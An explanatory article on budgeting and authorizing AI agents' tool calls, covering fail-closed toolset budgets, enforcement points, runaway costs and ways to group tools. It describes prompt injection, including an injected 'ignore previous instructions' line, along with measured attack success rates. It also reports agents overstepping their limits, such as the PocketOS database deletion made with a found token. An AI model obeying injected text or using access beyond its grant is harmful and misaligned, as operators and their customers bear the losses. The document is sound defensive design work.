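# Separate budgets for each set of an AI agent's tools, with refusal when no budget exists

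## Agents, toolsets and budgets: the basic design

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by choosing actions that other software carries out. The agent acts through *tools*, which are functions outside the model that do things like send mail, place an order or edit a customer's record. A *tool call* is one request by the agent to run a tool with particular arguments, such as the order function with a supplier, an item and a price. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Developers created all of them between November 2024 and February 2026, and a growing share take actions instead of just fetching information.

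An operator who deploys an agent has to decide which tools it may use and how much it may do with each. In this design, the operator makes both decisions by sorting the tools into sets and giving each set its own budget of money or actions. The agent cannot use a set that has no budget. Heavy use of one set therefore doesn't reduce the budget of another, and a tool that someone installed and forgot stays unused.

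### The path of a tool call

The operator's program runs an agent's tools, and the model only requests them. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the usual loop. The program sends the model a request along with a list of tools, giving each tool's name and the form its arguments must take. To call a tool, the model includes in its reply a block with the tool's name and a set of arguments. The program runs the function with those arguments and sends the output back to the model with the next request. The loop repeats until the model replies without calling a tool.

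Under MCP, the function is often on a separate server, so the program forwards the call there and relays the result. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page that covers this exchange, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person choosing them. The specification also requires servers to have access controls and to limit the rate of calls, though it gives no figures for those limits, and it recommends that a person always be able to deny a call.

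A limit on tool use has to act after the model requests a call and before the function runs, while ordinary code holds the request. An *enforcement point* is code outside the model that every tool call must pass through and that can refuse the call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes three places to put one: inside the application, in a small proxy running beside it, or at a central gateway. All three give the same protection, provided that no call with side effects can bypass the enforcement point. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports that checking a typical set of rules added less than a millisecond per call in the company's internal benchmarks, which is very little compared with the wait for a language model.

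The proviso is hard to meet for tools that run on the model provider's own machines. For web search, web fetching and code execution, Anthropic's servers usually run the operation and pass the output to the model before the operator's program sees anything. The operator can switch such a tool on or off, but the operator's code usually runs too late to refuse a single call. Either the provider has to check each call, or the operator has to supply its own search tool.

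### Why the model's judgement is not a permission check

Telling the model its limits and trusting it to keep them would be simpler but less reliable, because the model receives those limits as text, along with everything else it reads. *Prompt injection* is text in a page, message or tool result that leads the agent to follow an attacker's instructions. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives a standard case in which a tool's output contains a line telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send the user's whole chat history to an outside site. The agent is liable to take this for a valid new instruction. An agent that buys things constantly reads suppliers' pages, and any supplier can put such a line in one.

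The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts there will be a complete cure for prompt injection. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes its reasoning that a language model doesn't distinguish between data and instructions and only predicts the next fragment of text. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore treats the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advises reducing both the risk and the impact, and reconsidering the use of a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Budgets help reduce the impact, but they don't make injection rarer.

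How often models succumb to injections varies a good deal by model. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models against injections that presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, of the kind suited to high-volume work, attempted the unauthorized call in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. The test ran in a sandbox, so no money moved. One flagship, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted the call. Even that result, about as good as such evidence gets, is weak support for trusting a model to police itself, because an attacker can write attacks that the test didn't include.

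Much of the software for building agents lets the model decide whether a tool call runs, unless the developer adds a check. Mellafe Zuvic audited three code libraries: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can see, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. Mellafe Zuvic tested LangChain with a scripted output from a hijacked model, which asked to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The library's default code made the change on a mock payment system. ScopeGate, an enforcement point that Mellafe Zuvic built for the purpose, refused the same request because the account was not on the operator's list.

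An attacker who can steer an agent's model with injected text can potentially steer a second model assigned to check it in the same way, as Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found none that trusts a language model alone to determine whether an action is safe. Sixteen let people set boundaries on what the agent can reach, and 14 let them write policies. These policies are often weaker than they sound, because production systems tend to take them in plain language and leave the same model to interpret them. Wang and colleagues liken this to asking the agent to promise to behave. A budget avoids that weakness because a person sets the limit beforehand and a program does the arithmetic.

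### The rule

A *toolset* is a named group of tools that an operator grants, limits and withdraws together. A *budget* is a finite allowance for one toolset, in a stated unit (money, calls, messages, edits, tokens or time) and for a stated period. A *per-call cap* is the most that one call may use, whatever remains in the budget. With these terms the rule is short. A tool call runs only if

1. its tool belongs to a toolset,
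2. that toolset has a budget entry, and
3. the call fits both the per-call cap and the remainder of the budget.

In every other case the enforcement point refuses the call.

If a toolset has a budget of *B* and a per-call cap of *c*, and the agent has already used *u* of the budget, a call that would use an amount *a* meets the third condition when 0 ≤ *a* ≤ min(*c*, *B* − *u*). If the operator has set no per-call cap, the upper limit is *B* − *u*.

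Without the lower bound, an order for minus $100 would increase the budget. *Concordat* (2026), a system for running agents with budgets in tokens, tool calls and dollars, accepts only finite, non-negative amounts for similar reasons. The wording of the check also matters. An early version of ScopeGate used a naive money comparison that let through the special value NaN ("not a number"). Any greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a program that rejects only amounts over the ceiling will accept NaN. The corrected check accepts only finite numbers within the permitted range, so it rejects NaN.

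A toolset is *unprovisioned* when it is installed or visible to the agent but nobody has created a budget entry for it. When software encounters a missing entry, a missing answer or a broken component, it can *fail open*, which means allowing the call, or *fail closed*, which means refusing it. The first two conditions make the design fail closed. A tool that no one has assigned to a toolset fails the first condition, and an unprovisioned toolset fails the second. Neither case is unusual, because MCP allows a server's list of tools to change over time, so an agent can gain a tool that its operator has never considered.

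All this assumes that the model cannot alter the entries. The model proposes the amount of an order, and the enforcement point checks it against a cap, a remainder and an assignment of tools to sets, none of which come from the model. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of ScopeGate's policy derive from a model's output at any stage, including the first draft. Otherwise the injection that corrupts the call could also corrupt the limit.

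### The purchasing agent

To illustrate the rule, suppose an agent buys supplies for a company, and its operator has installed five toolsets but set budgets for only four of them.

| Toolset | Daily budget | What one call uses |
|---|---|---|
| Paid data lookups | $40 | $0.10 |
| Orders | $500 | The price of the order, with a cap of $200 |
| Mail | 20 messages | 1 message |
| Record edits | 50 edits | 1 edit |
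| Refunds | No entry | Not applicable |

At the start of the day, the agent asks to place a $60 order. The order tool belongs to the orders toolset, the toolset has an entry, and $60 is below both the $200 cap and the remaining $500. The enforcement point allows the call, and $440 is left.

The next order is for $250. The remaining $440 would cover it, but the order exceeds the cap, so the enforcement point refuses it and the balance stays at $440.

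Then the agent tries to issue a $10 refund, the smallest of the three sums. The call fails at the second condition, before the enforcement point checks the amount. Although the refund tool is installed, visible to the model and part of a toolset, the refunds toolset has no budget entry. The refund cannot draw on the money left for orders, which belongs to another toolset's budget.

Later in the day, two more orders at the full $200 bring the orders budget down to $40, so a second $60 order is refused, although an identical one went through that morning.

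The rule does not check whether an order is sensible, so it allows sixty dollars for the wrong goods, or to a fraudulent supplier, as readily as sixty dollars well spent. ScopeGate addresses this problem with lists of approved accounts and destinations. However, it compares each payment with a ceiling and keeps no running total, so it would allow a long series of payments to an approved account if each were just under the ceiling. An operator who cares about both where the money goes and how much is spent needs both a check on destinations and a running total.

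### Where the parts come from

Most of the rule follows from three of the eight principles for designing protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of the three, *fail-safe defaults*, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to base access on permission instead of exclusion, so that the default is no access. The $10 refund is refused under this principle because no budget exists for it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this default makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to cause a refusal, and somebody soon complains, whereas an error in a mechanism that lists what to forbid tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

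*Complete mediation* requires checking authority on every access to every object, so an agent system must check every tool call. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of remembering earlier approvals to save time, and the same caution applies to agents. A system that does this has to update its stored approvals whenever the authority changes. *Least privilege* means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Separate budgets extend this principle from which tools an agent may use to how much it may do with them. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one calls for closer examination.

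The confusable deputy comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which in 1988 told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare wanted its compiler, a program that translates other programs, to record statistics on its own use, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write files in its home directory. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

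Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its home-directory permission and the user who ran it, and could not state which one it was using. An agent is in much the same position because it carries the operator's authority to spend while reading text from strangers. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable token that both designates an object and authorizes its use. With capabilities, the compiler would write debugging output only with a token from the user. A budget is cruder and would not have protected the billing file, because almost any budget allows a single write. Narrower permission would have protected it, because the compiler had permission for the whole directory but needed to write to only one file.

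The combination of toolsets, separate budgets and refusal when a budget is missing draws on known parts from operating systems, cloud quotas and the agent-security work of 2025 and 2026, and no single paper introduced all of it. Surapani and colleagues likewise say that no individual principle in their architecture for authorizing agents is new. Progent is an example of the policy part. As *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes it, Progent enforces a programmable policy on an agent's tool calls and lets the range of permitted actions only narrow unless the user explicitly approves more. For the accounting part, *Token Budgets* (2026) traces the practice of admitting work against a quota back decades. Language models differ in that the exact cost of a call is unknown until it ends, so the system has to set aside a cautious estimate first.

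The most similar design is probably *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents that gives capabilities and budgets separate roles. Its budgets limit how much permitted work may run but don't authorize that work. In the design described here, a budget entry both limits a toolset's use and helps authorize it, since no toolset can run without one. This gives the operator one less thing to remember, but it also means that an operator who creates an entry only to track a toolset's use also enables the toolset, perhaps unintentionally.

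## The losses that limits are meant to stop

An agent can cause its operator to lose money or data in at least four ways, and a limit that works against one may have no effect on another. All four can happen with the purchasing agent.

| Loss | Example | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway loop | The agent repeats a failing $0.10 lookup all night | The $40 daily budget, which ends the loop after 400 lookups |
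| Stolen credential | A thief copies the key to the lookup service and calls the service directly | A cap that the service itself enforces on the key |
| Destructive mistake | One of the day's 50 permitted edits blanks the main supplier's record | No budget for the tool, or a period in which someone can undo the call |
| Injected call | Text on a supplier's page leads the agent to order from a fraudster | The $200 cap on each order, and a list of approved suppliers |

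These losses can overlap. For instance, injected text can start a loop, as the security company Forcepoint showed in a simulation that SC Media covered. But each loss needs its limit in a different place, so an operator has to plan for each one separately.

### Runaway loops

Sajjad Khan's *Token Budgets* catalogs 63 confirmed incidents of agents overspending, drawn from 21 open-source projects and dating from 2023 to 2026. The catalog is probably the most systematic public record of such incidents.

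Khan looked at agent software projects on GitHub with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and kept those that offered a setting for budgets, costs or token limits, or had a reported issue whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched the projects' issue reports for terms such as "infinite loop", "runaway" and "token limit". The search produced 167 candidates, of which Khan kept the 110 that gave a figure for the loss, described a specific mechanism or included a maintainer's acknowledgement. Only 63 of those are overruns that a user suffered and reported. The other 47 consist of 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

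Khan also sorted all 110 rows by mechanism. Retry loops are the largest cluster, with 27 rows from 12 frameworks, followed by poor visibility of costs, with 22. Growth in the context, which is the text a model rereads at every step, accounts for 13 rows, and growth in stored data for another 13. In 12 rows, the framework lacked a dependable overall budget. Another 11 involve delegation, where several sub-agents can each see the same unspent money and all spend it. Six rows involve provider settings that the software silently dropped, and six involve the unexpected cost of images and other media.

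A single user reported the largest loss in the catalog, about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because the step that compacts the conversation history got stuck in a loop. Developers patched that fault within two days. Fixes in the catalog generally came quickly, but Khan found no case where anyone prevented an overrun before at least one user had paid for it.

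A loop can also become more expensive as it runs. SC Media quotes an example from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of security risks. A turn costs about $0.001 at the start of the session and about $0.50 by the hundredth turn, because the agent reprocesses an ever longer history. If the cost rises steadily, the hundred turns cost about $25 in total. A one-dollar cap on each call would not block any of them, so stopping the session would require a limit on its total cost.

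Khan argues that a cap on total spending limits the money lost in all eight clusters, whatever went wrong first. The cap doesn't repair the fault, so an agent stuck in a loop still fails at its task but wastes less money. The cap also depends on accurate usage figures, so the 22 cases of poor visibility matter here. If a provider leaves some usage out of its reports, a program that relies on them will let the agent overspend.

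### Reliability of the catalog

A second rater, who had not seen the original labels, coded the rows again. Khan measured the agreement between the two sets of labels with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two people would produce by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the type of case, the raters agreed in 89.4% of 113 ratings. They would have agreed in about 35% by chance, so kappa is 0.837, which is high. On the mechanism, kappa is only 0.44.

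The cluster sizes are therefore rough. The raters reliably recognized poor cost visibility (0.78) and media costs (0.65), but the other mechanisms overlap, including retry loops, the largest cluster. Khan calls the grouping exploratory and bases no claims on the exact counts.

The higher figure also covers only the raters' choice among four labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's comment and feature request. The total of 63 comes from a separate division of the rows, which the second rater did not score. Since 82 rows carry one of the two bug labels, another careful reader could arrive at a different total.

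Operators can't learn from these cases how often agents overspend. Khan chose projects partly because they showed signs of the problem and then searched them for it, so the catalog can show only that overruns recur in independently built software. Estimating a frequency would also require a count of the agent runs that ended without trouble, which nobody has. The catalog also has no closed-source products. The yearly totals rise from 18 cases in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but agent use grew over the same period, so the rise isn't evidence that agents became more wasteful.

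Khan tested the selection problem by examining 20 more projects, chosen by popularity whether or not they mentioned costs. Twelve had at least one issue that seemed to qualify. This makes it less likely that the search terms produced the pattern, although only one person coded these issues. The 12 in 20 figure is the share of projects with any such report, and it doesn't measure the share of runs that go wrong. The catalog is a good reason to limit total spending, but an operator can't use it to calculate an expected loss.

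### Stolen credentials

A thief with a stolen API key, the string of characters that identifies the account to bill, can run up charges much larger than the largest loss in the catalog. In February 2026, someone used the stolen key of a Mexican software firm with three developers to generate text and images with Google's Gemini models. The charges came to $82,314.44 in 48 hours; the firm normally spent $180 a month. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* took these details from a Reddit post by one of the developers. The Hacker News (2026), which dates the charges to February 11 and 12, also relied on a Reddit post, so the figure is the victim's own claim.

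Daily spending rose more than 6,000-fold. The developer's figure of 455-fold compares two days' charges with a month's. According to the developer, Google first cited its shared responsibility model, under which customers protect their own keys, and indicated that the charges would probably stand.

A budget inside the firm's own software would not have helped, because the thief did not need to use that software. The limit had to be at Google. According to Tom's Hardware, some Gemini customers could set quotas on requests per day or per minute, while Google Cloud customers could set alerts for when spending reached a given amount. An alert leaves the key working, so it helps only if somebody reads it and acts in time. Even a spending cap may not hold. Tom's Hardware reported that in another case, a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap was billed $18,000 after an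 attacker sent 60,000 requests through a forgotten public key. An operator should find out whether a provider's "budget" refuses calls or only reports them, and how quickly it acts.

Nobody has established how the thief got the firm's key. One possibility is a fault that the company Truffle Security disclosed that same month. Google had long told developers that keys for services such as Maps were safe to put in public web pages. But if someone later enabled Gemini in the same project, the old public key could use Gemini too, and the developer got no warning (Willison, 2026). Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys in a public archive of web pages, including several of Google's own. In effect, enabling a service gave every unrestricted key in the project permission to use it, which is the opposite of refusing any use that has no budget. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege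 Escalation Issue* reports that Gemini now rejects unrestricted keys, and that Google set September 2026 as the date for rejecting all keys of the old type.

### A single destructive call

On April 24, 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Crane, who founded PocketOS, wrote that the deletion took one call and nine seconds. Some rental firms could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

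PocketOS kept its database with the cloud host Railway, and Abdelwahab gives Railway's side of the story in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. An agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account. It used the token to send Railway a delete command, though nobody had told it to delete anything. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but its API carried them out at once.

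Crane first reported that the backups were gone too. Railway later recovered all the data, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

As with Tymshare's billing file, a budget of even one call a day would have allowed the damage. So would a spending limit, because deleting a database costs almost nothing. Giving deletion tools no budget at all is safer, but even that might have failed here. The agent wrote its own request with a token it had found, and such a request can bypass an enforcement point that guards only the agent's official tools. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single environment, and one that couldn't reach the production database would have prevented the loss. The delay would have made the deletion easy to reverse.

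When asked afterwards to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, so having rules in its instructions evidently hadn't been enough. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 incidents in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. If that total is roughly right, PocketOS isn't an isolated case, though Cyera sells protection against such damage and has an interest in a high count.

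### Injected calls and the OWASP ranking

Prompt injection has far fewer publicly recorded incidents. OWASP ranks it first in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, as it did in earlier editions. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not make the list on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to stop injections, so that few clean examples reach public databases. That may be so, but the count would also be low if successful injections were rarer than specialists fear, or if victims often mistook them for ordinary errors by the agent.

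Two other entries on the list correspond more closely to the losses already described. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025) defines *unbounded consumption* as an application allowing excessive and uncontrolled use of a model. This entry covers runaway bills, stolen keys, service outages and the copying of models, and it rose from tenth place in 2025 to sixth in 2026. *Excessive agency* covers damage by agents with more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need, and the PocketOS deletion is a clear example. It rose from sixth place to third over the same period.

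OWASP (2026) says it tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents for the new edition, but a rise in rank doesn't measure a rise in losses. Invicti, a security-software company, attributes the move to sixth place partly to a new definition, which shifted the emphasis from outages to costs. Attackers can now trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves, and a single request to a reasoning model with many tools can cost far more than an ordinary request. OWASP therefore considers limits on the number of requests insufficient and calls for spending caps as well.

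OWASP's advice on injection, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, is close to the NCSC's: assume that some attacks will succeed, and limit what they can do. For budgeting, the main difference between an attack and a faulty loop is that an attacker can choose the amounts. A loop spends whatever its calls happen to cost, but an attacker who discovers the purchasing agent's $200 cap can have it place two orders for $200 and one for $100, which uses up the day's $500. The operator should therefore set each budget at a sum the company could afford to lose in full, even if the agent normally spends only a small part of it.

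## Grouping tools into toolsets

How much harm an agent can do within a budget depends on which tools share it. Twenty calls a day is a modest limit for a tool that sends mail, but it would allow serious harm with a tool that deletes customer accounts, so the two shouldn't share a budget. The operator therefore has to group the tools before setting the size of each budget.

### The procedure

The operator first lists every tool the agent has. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for narrowing agents' access to tools, tested several ways of making this list on agents built from a pool of 20 tools. A program that searched the agents' code found 89.5% of the tools, but nearly two-thirds of its entries were wrong. When the researchers also ran the agents to confirm that each tool worked, the list covered 99.7% of the tools and had no false entries.

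Code doesn't always show the tools that an agent gets from outside servers. To simulate this, the researchers removed 5 of the 20 tools from a finished list. An automated search recovered about a fifth of the missing tools, and about three-quarters when it also had a list of names to check. Operators should therefore keep a written list of the tools they expect and compare it with what the agent can call.

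For each tool, the operator then records four facts:

1. **Effect.** The tool may read, write, send, pay or delete.
2. **Reversibility.** Someone may be able to undo the call, perhaps only for a limited time.
3. **Credential.** The tool acts through a particular key or account.
4. **Unit of harm.** The damage grows with some quantity, such as dollars, messages or records.

Tools that match on all four facts form a toolset. For the purchasing agent, the record might look like this:

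| Tool | Effect | Reversible? | Credential | Unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a price | Read | No, the fee is spent | Data-service key | Dollars |
| Place an order | Pay | Until the supplier ships | Purchasing account | Dollars |
| Send mail | Send | No | Company mailbox | Messages |
| Edit a record | Write | Yes, from the change history | Database account | Records |
| Issue a refund | Pay | No | Payment-processor key | Dollars |

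Orders and refunds belong in separate toolsets, though an operator in a hurry might combine them as "payments" because both move money. They match on only two of the four facts. The company can cancel an order before it ships, and it normally gets goods for its money. A refund sends money to a customer's card, gets the company nothing in return and uses a different key. If the two tools shared the $500 budget, creating that budget for orders would also enable refunds. An injected instruction could then send the whole $500 to a stranger's card, and a list of approved suppliers wouldn't prevent it.

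The record-editing tool is harder to group because its calls can have very different effects. Changing a supplier's phone number is a small edit, while changing its bank details redirects every later payment, much like the payout attack that Mellafe Zuvic staged. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) handles this by classifying each call instead of each tool, recording the resource the call touches and its effect on that resource. A simpler remedy is to replace the tool with two narrower ones, one that edits contact details and one that edits bank details and has no budget.

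### Vendors' products and their permissions

The procedure groups tools mainly by effect, then subdivides them by the other three facts. Other groupings are easier to set up or give tighter control, but each has drawbacks.

| Grouping | Where the mail tool goes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| By vendor product | With everything else the mail service offers | Reading, sending and deleting share a budget |
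| By effect alone | With every other tool that sends | One set can span several credentials |
| By task | With the other tools for, say, chasing a late delivery | Someone must define each task and when it ends |
| By single tool | In a set of its own | Many entries to write and maintain |

Grouping tools by product takes the least work because the vendor has already packaged them. It also produces the coarsest sets, and an agent can use a coarse set's whole budget on its most dangerous tool. If a mail toolset has a budget of 20 calls and includes a delete function, the agent can delete 20 messages, even if the operator was only thinking of sending. Wang and colleagues describe a case from July 2025 in which a Replit coding agent deleted a production database. They trace the deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task.

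Vendors usually offer finer divisions too. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an outside program access to an account without sharing the password. The service divides its functions into *scopes*, and the program can use only those the person approves. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses these scopes to work out automatically the least access an agent needs.

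MiniScope starts with the service's public documentation, which lists the functions that each scope permits. It places one scope below another if the second permits everything the first does and more. Scope names are a poor guide to this order. In Google Calendar, for instance, the scope named for reading events permits fewer functions than the one named for reading only public events.

When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make. MiniScope then chooses scopes so as to minimize

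Σ cost(*s*) · *x*ₛ

on condition that at least one chosen scope permits each planned call. Here *x*ₛ is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(*s*) is the number of functions that *s* permits.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call can grant too much. Suppose a scope with three functions and another with four both permit the first call, but only the larger one permits the second. This method would grant both scopes, although the larger one is enough. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, for example, the scopes offer more than one way to permit 24 of the 37 functions.

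An agent under MiniScope starts with no permissions. The user can approve a new scope once, for the session, or permanently, and MiniScope refuses any call outside the approved scopes. It also keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent, which could otherwise call the service directly.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with requests written by a language model. It added 1–6% to the running time. They also asked five language models to choose the scopes. On average, these choices permitted 1.03 to 2.19 times as many functions as MiniScope's, depending on the model and the kind of request. GPT-5 came closest to MiniScope, but using it added about $0.063 to each request that involved several applications.

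The researchers then examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission for 50 functions when 32 would have been enough. It could have modified and deleted mail, although ChatGPT's interface described it as read-only. Vendors may have corrected these connectors since December 2025, but the finding is a good reason to check a connector's scopes before giving it a budget.

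MiniScope has two limitations that matter for budgeting. First, it measures a scope's danger crudely, by counting functions, so a scope with one function that deletes mail scores lower than a scope with ten that read it. The method works with other scores, so an operator could give more weight to payments and deletions. Second, MiniScope doesn't prevent misuse within an approved scope. If the user has approved sending mail, an injected instruction can still make the agent send it to the wrong person, though a budget can limit how often that happens. The tests didn't include attacks, so they show how narrow the permissions are but not how much harm they prevent.

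### Grouping by effect

AgenTRIM, which was tested against attacks, groups tools mainly by effect. It compiles a list of the tools, then has a language model label each one high risk if it changes something and low risk if it only reads. At each step, AgenTRIM shows the agent only the tools that seem relevant and checks high-risk calls before they run.

Betser and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks in which some of the data contains injected instructions. They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of test attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's intended action. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the figures are averages over five runs.

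| AgentDojo tasks | Attack success without AgenTRIM | Attack success with AgenTRIM |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 13.4% | 0% |
| Travel | 6.6% | 0% |
| Banking | 36.5% | 0.9% |
| Slack | 56.4% | 12.7% |
| All | 24.3% | 2.3% |

The agent also completed more of its ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it, 77.1% compared with 71.1%, but it took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much to run. A simpler filter on the tools reduced attack success to 4.6%, but the agent then completed only 62.8% of its ordinary tasks. AgenTRIM therefore improves on simple filtering mainly by letting the agent complete more tasks.

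These results probably overstate AgenTRIM's security somewhat, because the injections were the benchmark's standard ones. An attacker who knew about AgenTRIM could target the language model that checks its high-risk calls. The researchers also varied the labels, which tests grouping by effect more directly. When they labelled every tool low risk, attack success rose sharply. When they labelled every tool high risk, the agent completed far fewer tasks. Swapping the two labels made both safety and performance worse. The labels evidently matter, so an operator should check them by hand.

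Roughly 10 of the 14 or so attacks that still succeeded did so because AgenTRIM classes fetching a web page as reading. In the Slack tasks, an injected instruction told the agent to visit a particular website. AgenTRIM let the call through, and the attack worked in about half of 21 tasks. Among the other 606 attacked tasks, only three to five attacks succeeded.

Fetching a page can do harm because the request goes to a server that someone else controls, and the address can carry data. The operator should record such a tool as one that sends in the procedure above. Reading confidential data can also be harmful in itself, as Betser and colleagues acknowledge for medical records.

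Even with more levels, tools that do very different things can still share a budget. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes three tiers for programming agents, which are reading, editing within an isolated workspace, and full access, which includes network access, deployment, publishing software and destructive file operations. The third tier may be a sensible guide to when a person should approve a call, but if it were a single toolset, an agent could use a budget meant for publishing to delete files.

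### Grouping by task or by single tool

An agent rarely needs all of its tools at once. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a plan that calculates a total and then mails it to someone. During the first step, the agent should have access only to the calculator, so that an injected instruction can't make it send mail.

Santos-Grueiro built a system called PORTICO that withdraws access when the need for it ends. For each task, someone writes a contract stating what the agent can use at the start, what it can request later and which event ends each grant. In one example, an agent changing a program needs temporary access to a second file and loses that access once the tests pass. In trials, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse access after it had ended, while a version that gave the same access but never withdrew it allowed all ten. The trials show that the mechanism works, but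 not how often agents would make such attempts in practice.

Budgets work poorly when tools are grouped by task. If three tasks all involve mail and each has its own budget of 20 messages, the agent can send 60. The contracts also take effort to write, and one that omits something the task needs will block legitimate work. It is usually better to keep one lasting budget for each toolset and let the current task determine which toolsets are open. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which roles set an agent's lasting limits and each step gets narrower access.

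The finest grouping gives every tool its own budget. No tool can use another's budget, but the number of budgets grows quickly. Gmail has 79 functions in 10 scopes, and Slack has 247 in 84. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of about three months of Gmail requests, a cautious user, played by a language model, had to confirm about four times as many requests when permissions covered single functions instead of scopes. No real users took part, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

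An operator who has to set hundreds of budgets might give them all the same generous default, and separate toolsets would then do little to limit the agent. Similarly, Wang and colleagues point out that users tire of approving requests and click "always allow", which widens the agent's access with nothing to narrow it again. A tool that makes payments, deletes data or changes bank details should have its own set, but ten functions that read the same public catalog through the same key can share one.

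### General-purpose tools

Some tools don't fit into any group because they can do the work of many others. The main example is a *shell*, which runs whatever commands the agent gives it. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) calls bash, a common shell, a "meta-tool" because a model can use it to install software and create new tools as it works. Similarly, if a browser is logged in to a supplier's website, the agent can place an order there without using the orders toolset or its $500 budget.

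The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did not need a deletion tool. According to Abdelwahab, it sent the deletion command with curl, an ordinary command-line program for web requests. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent's token came from a file unrelated to the task.

PocketOS lost its database to a single command, so counting shell commands provides little protection. The risk depends on what the shell can reach. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, explains that tools inherit the credentials, network connections and privileges of the environment where they run. Tools that start automated build and deployment jobs can be even more powerful, because the agent may run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few privileges, while the job it starts has production passwords and permission to deploy software.

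Goel tested some of these risks with an agent running on GPT-5.1 that had five tools, including a shell. In a task that only required reading and writing files, the agent used the shell in 4 of 10 runs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) also finds that agents often choose more powerful tools than they need. Removing the shell from the permitted tools stopped the agent from using it. In another of Goel's scenarios, the agent accessed secrets stored in its environment in all 10 runs, and removing the secrets stopped that. Because an agent can't use what isn't there, such measures are more dependable than instructions.

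If the agent doesn't need a shell, the operator should leave it out. If it does, the operator should run the shell in a sandbox that holds no credentials for the other toolsets and cannot connect to their services directly. *AOrchestra* (2026), a system that creates sub-agents, restricts web access this way. Its agents can run code in an isolated directory, but they can reach the web only through designated tools, not by sending raw requests. It also blocks certain destructive commands, but blocking commands is weaker protection by itself because a short program can often delete a file without using the delete command.

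Railway now offers a server with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens that aren't stored on the user's disk. It blocks the route used against PocketOS only if the agent's shell can't find an older token elsewhere, although Abdelwahab says it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. An operator can check for such tokens by listing every credential and service the shell can reach. If the purchasing agent's shell can reach the payment processor and its key, it can issue refunds regardless of its budget entries.

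### Combinations to forbid

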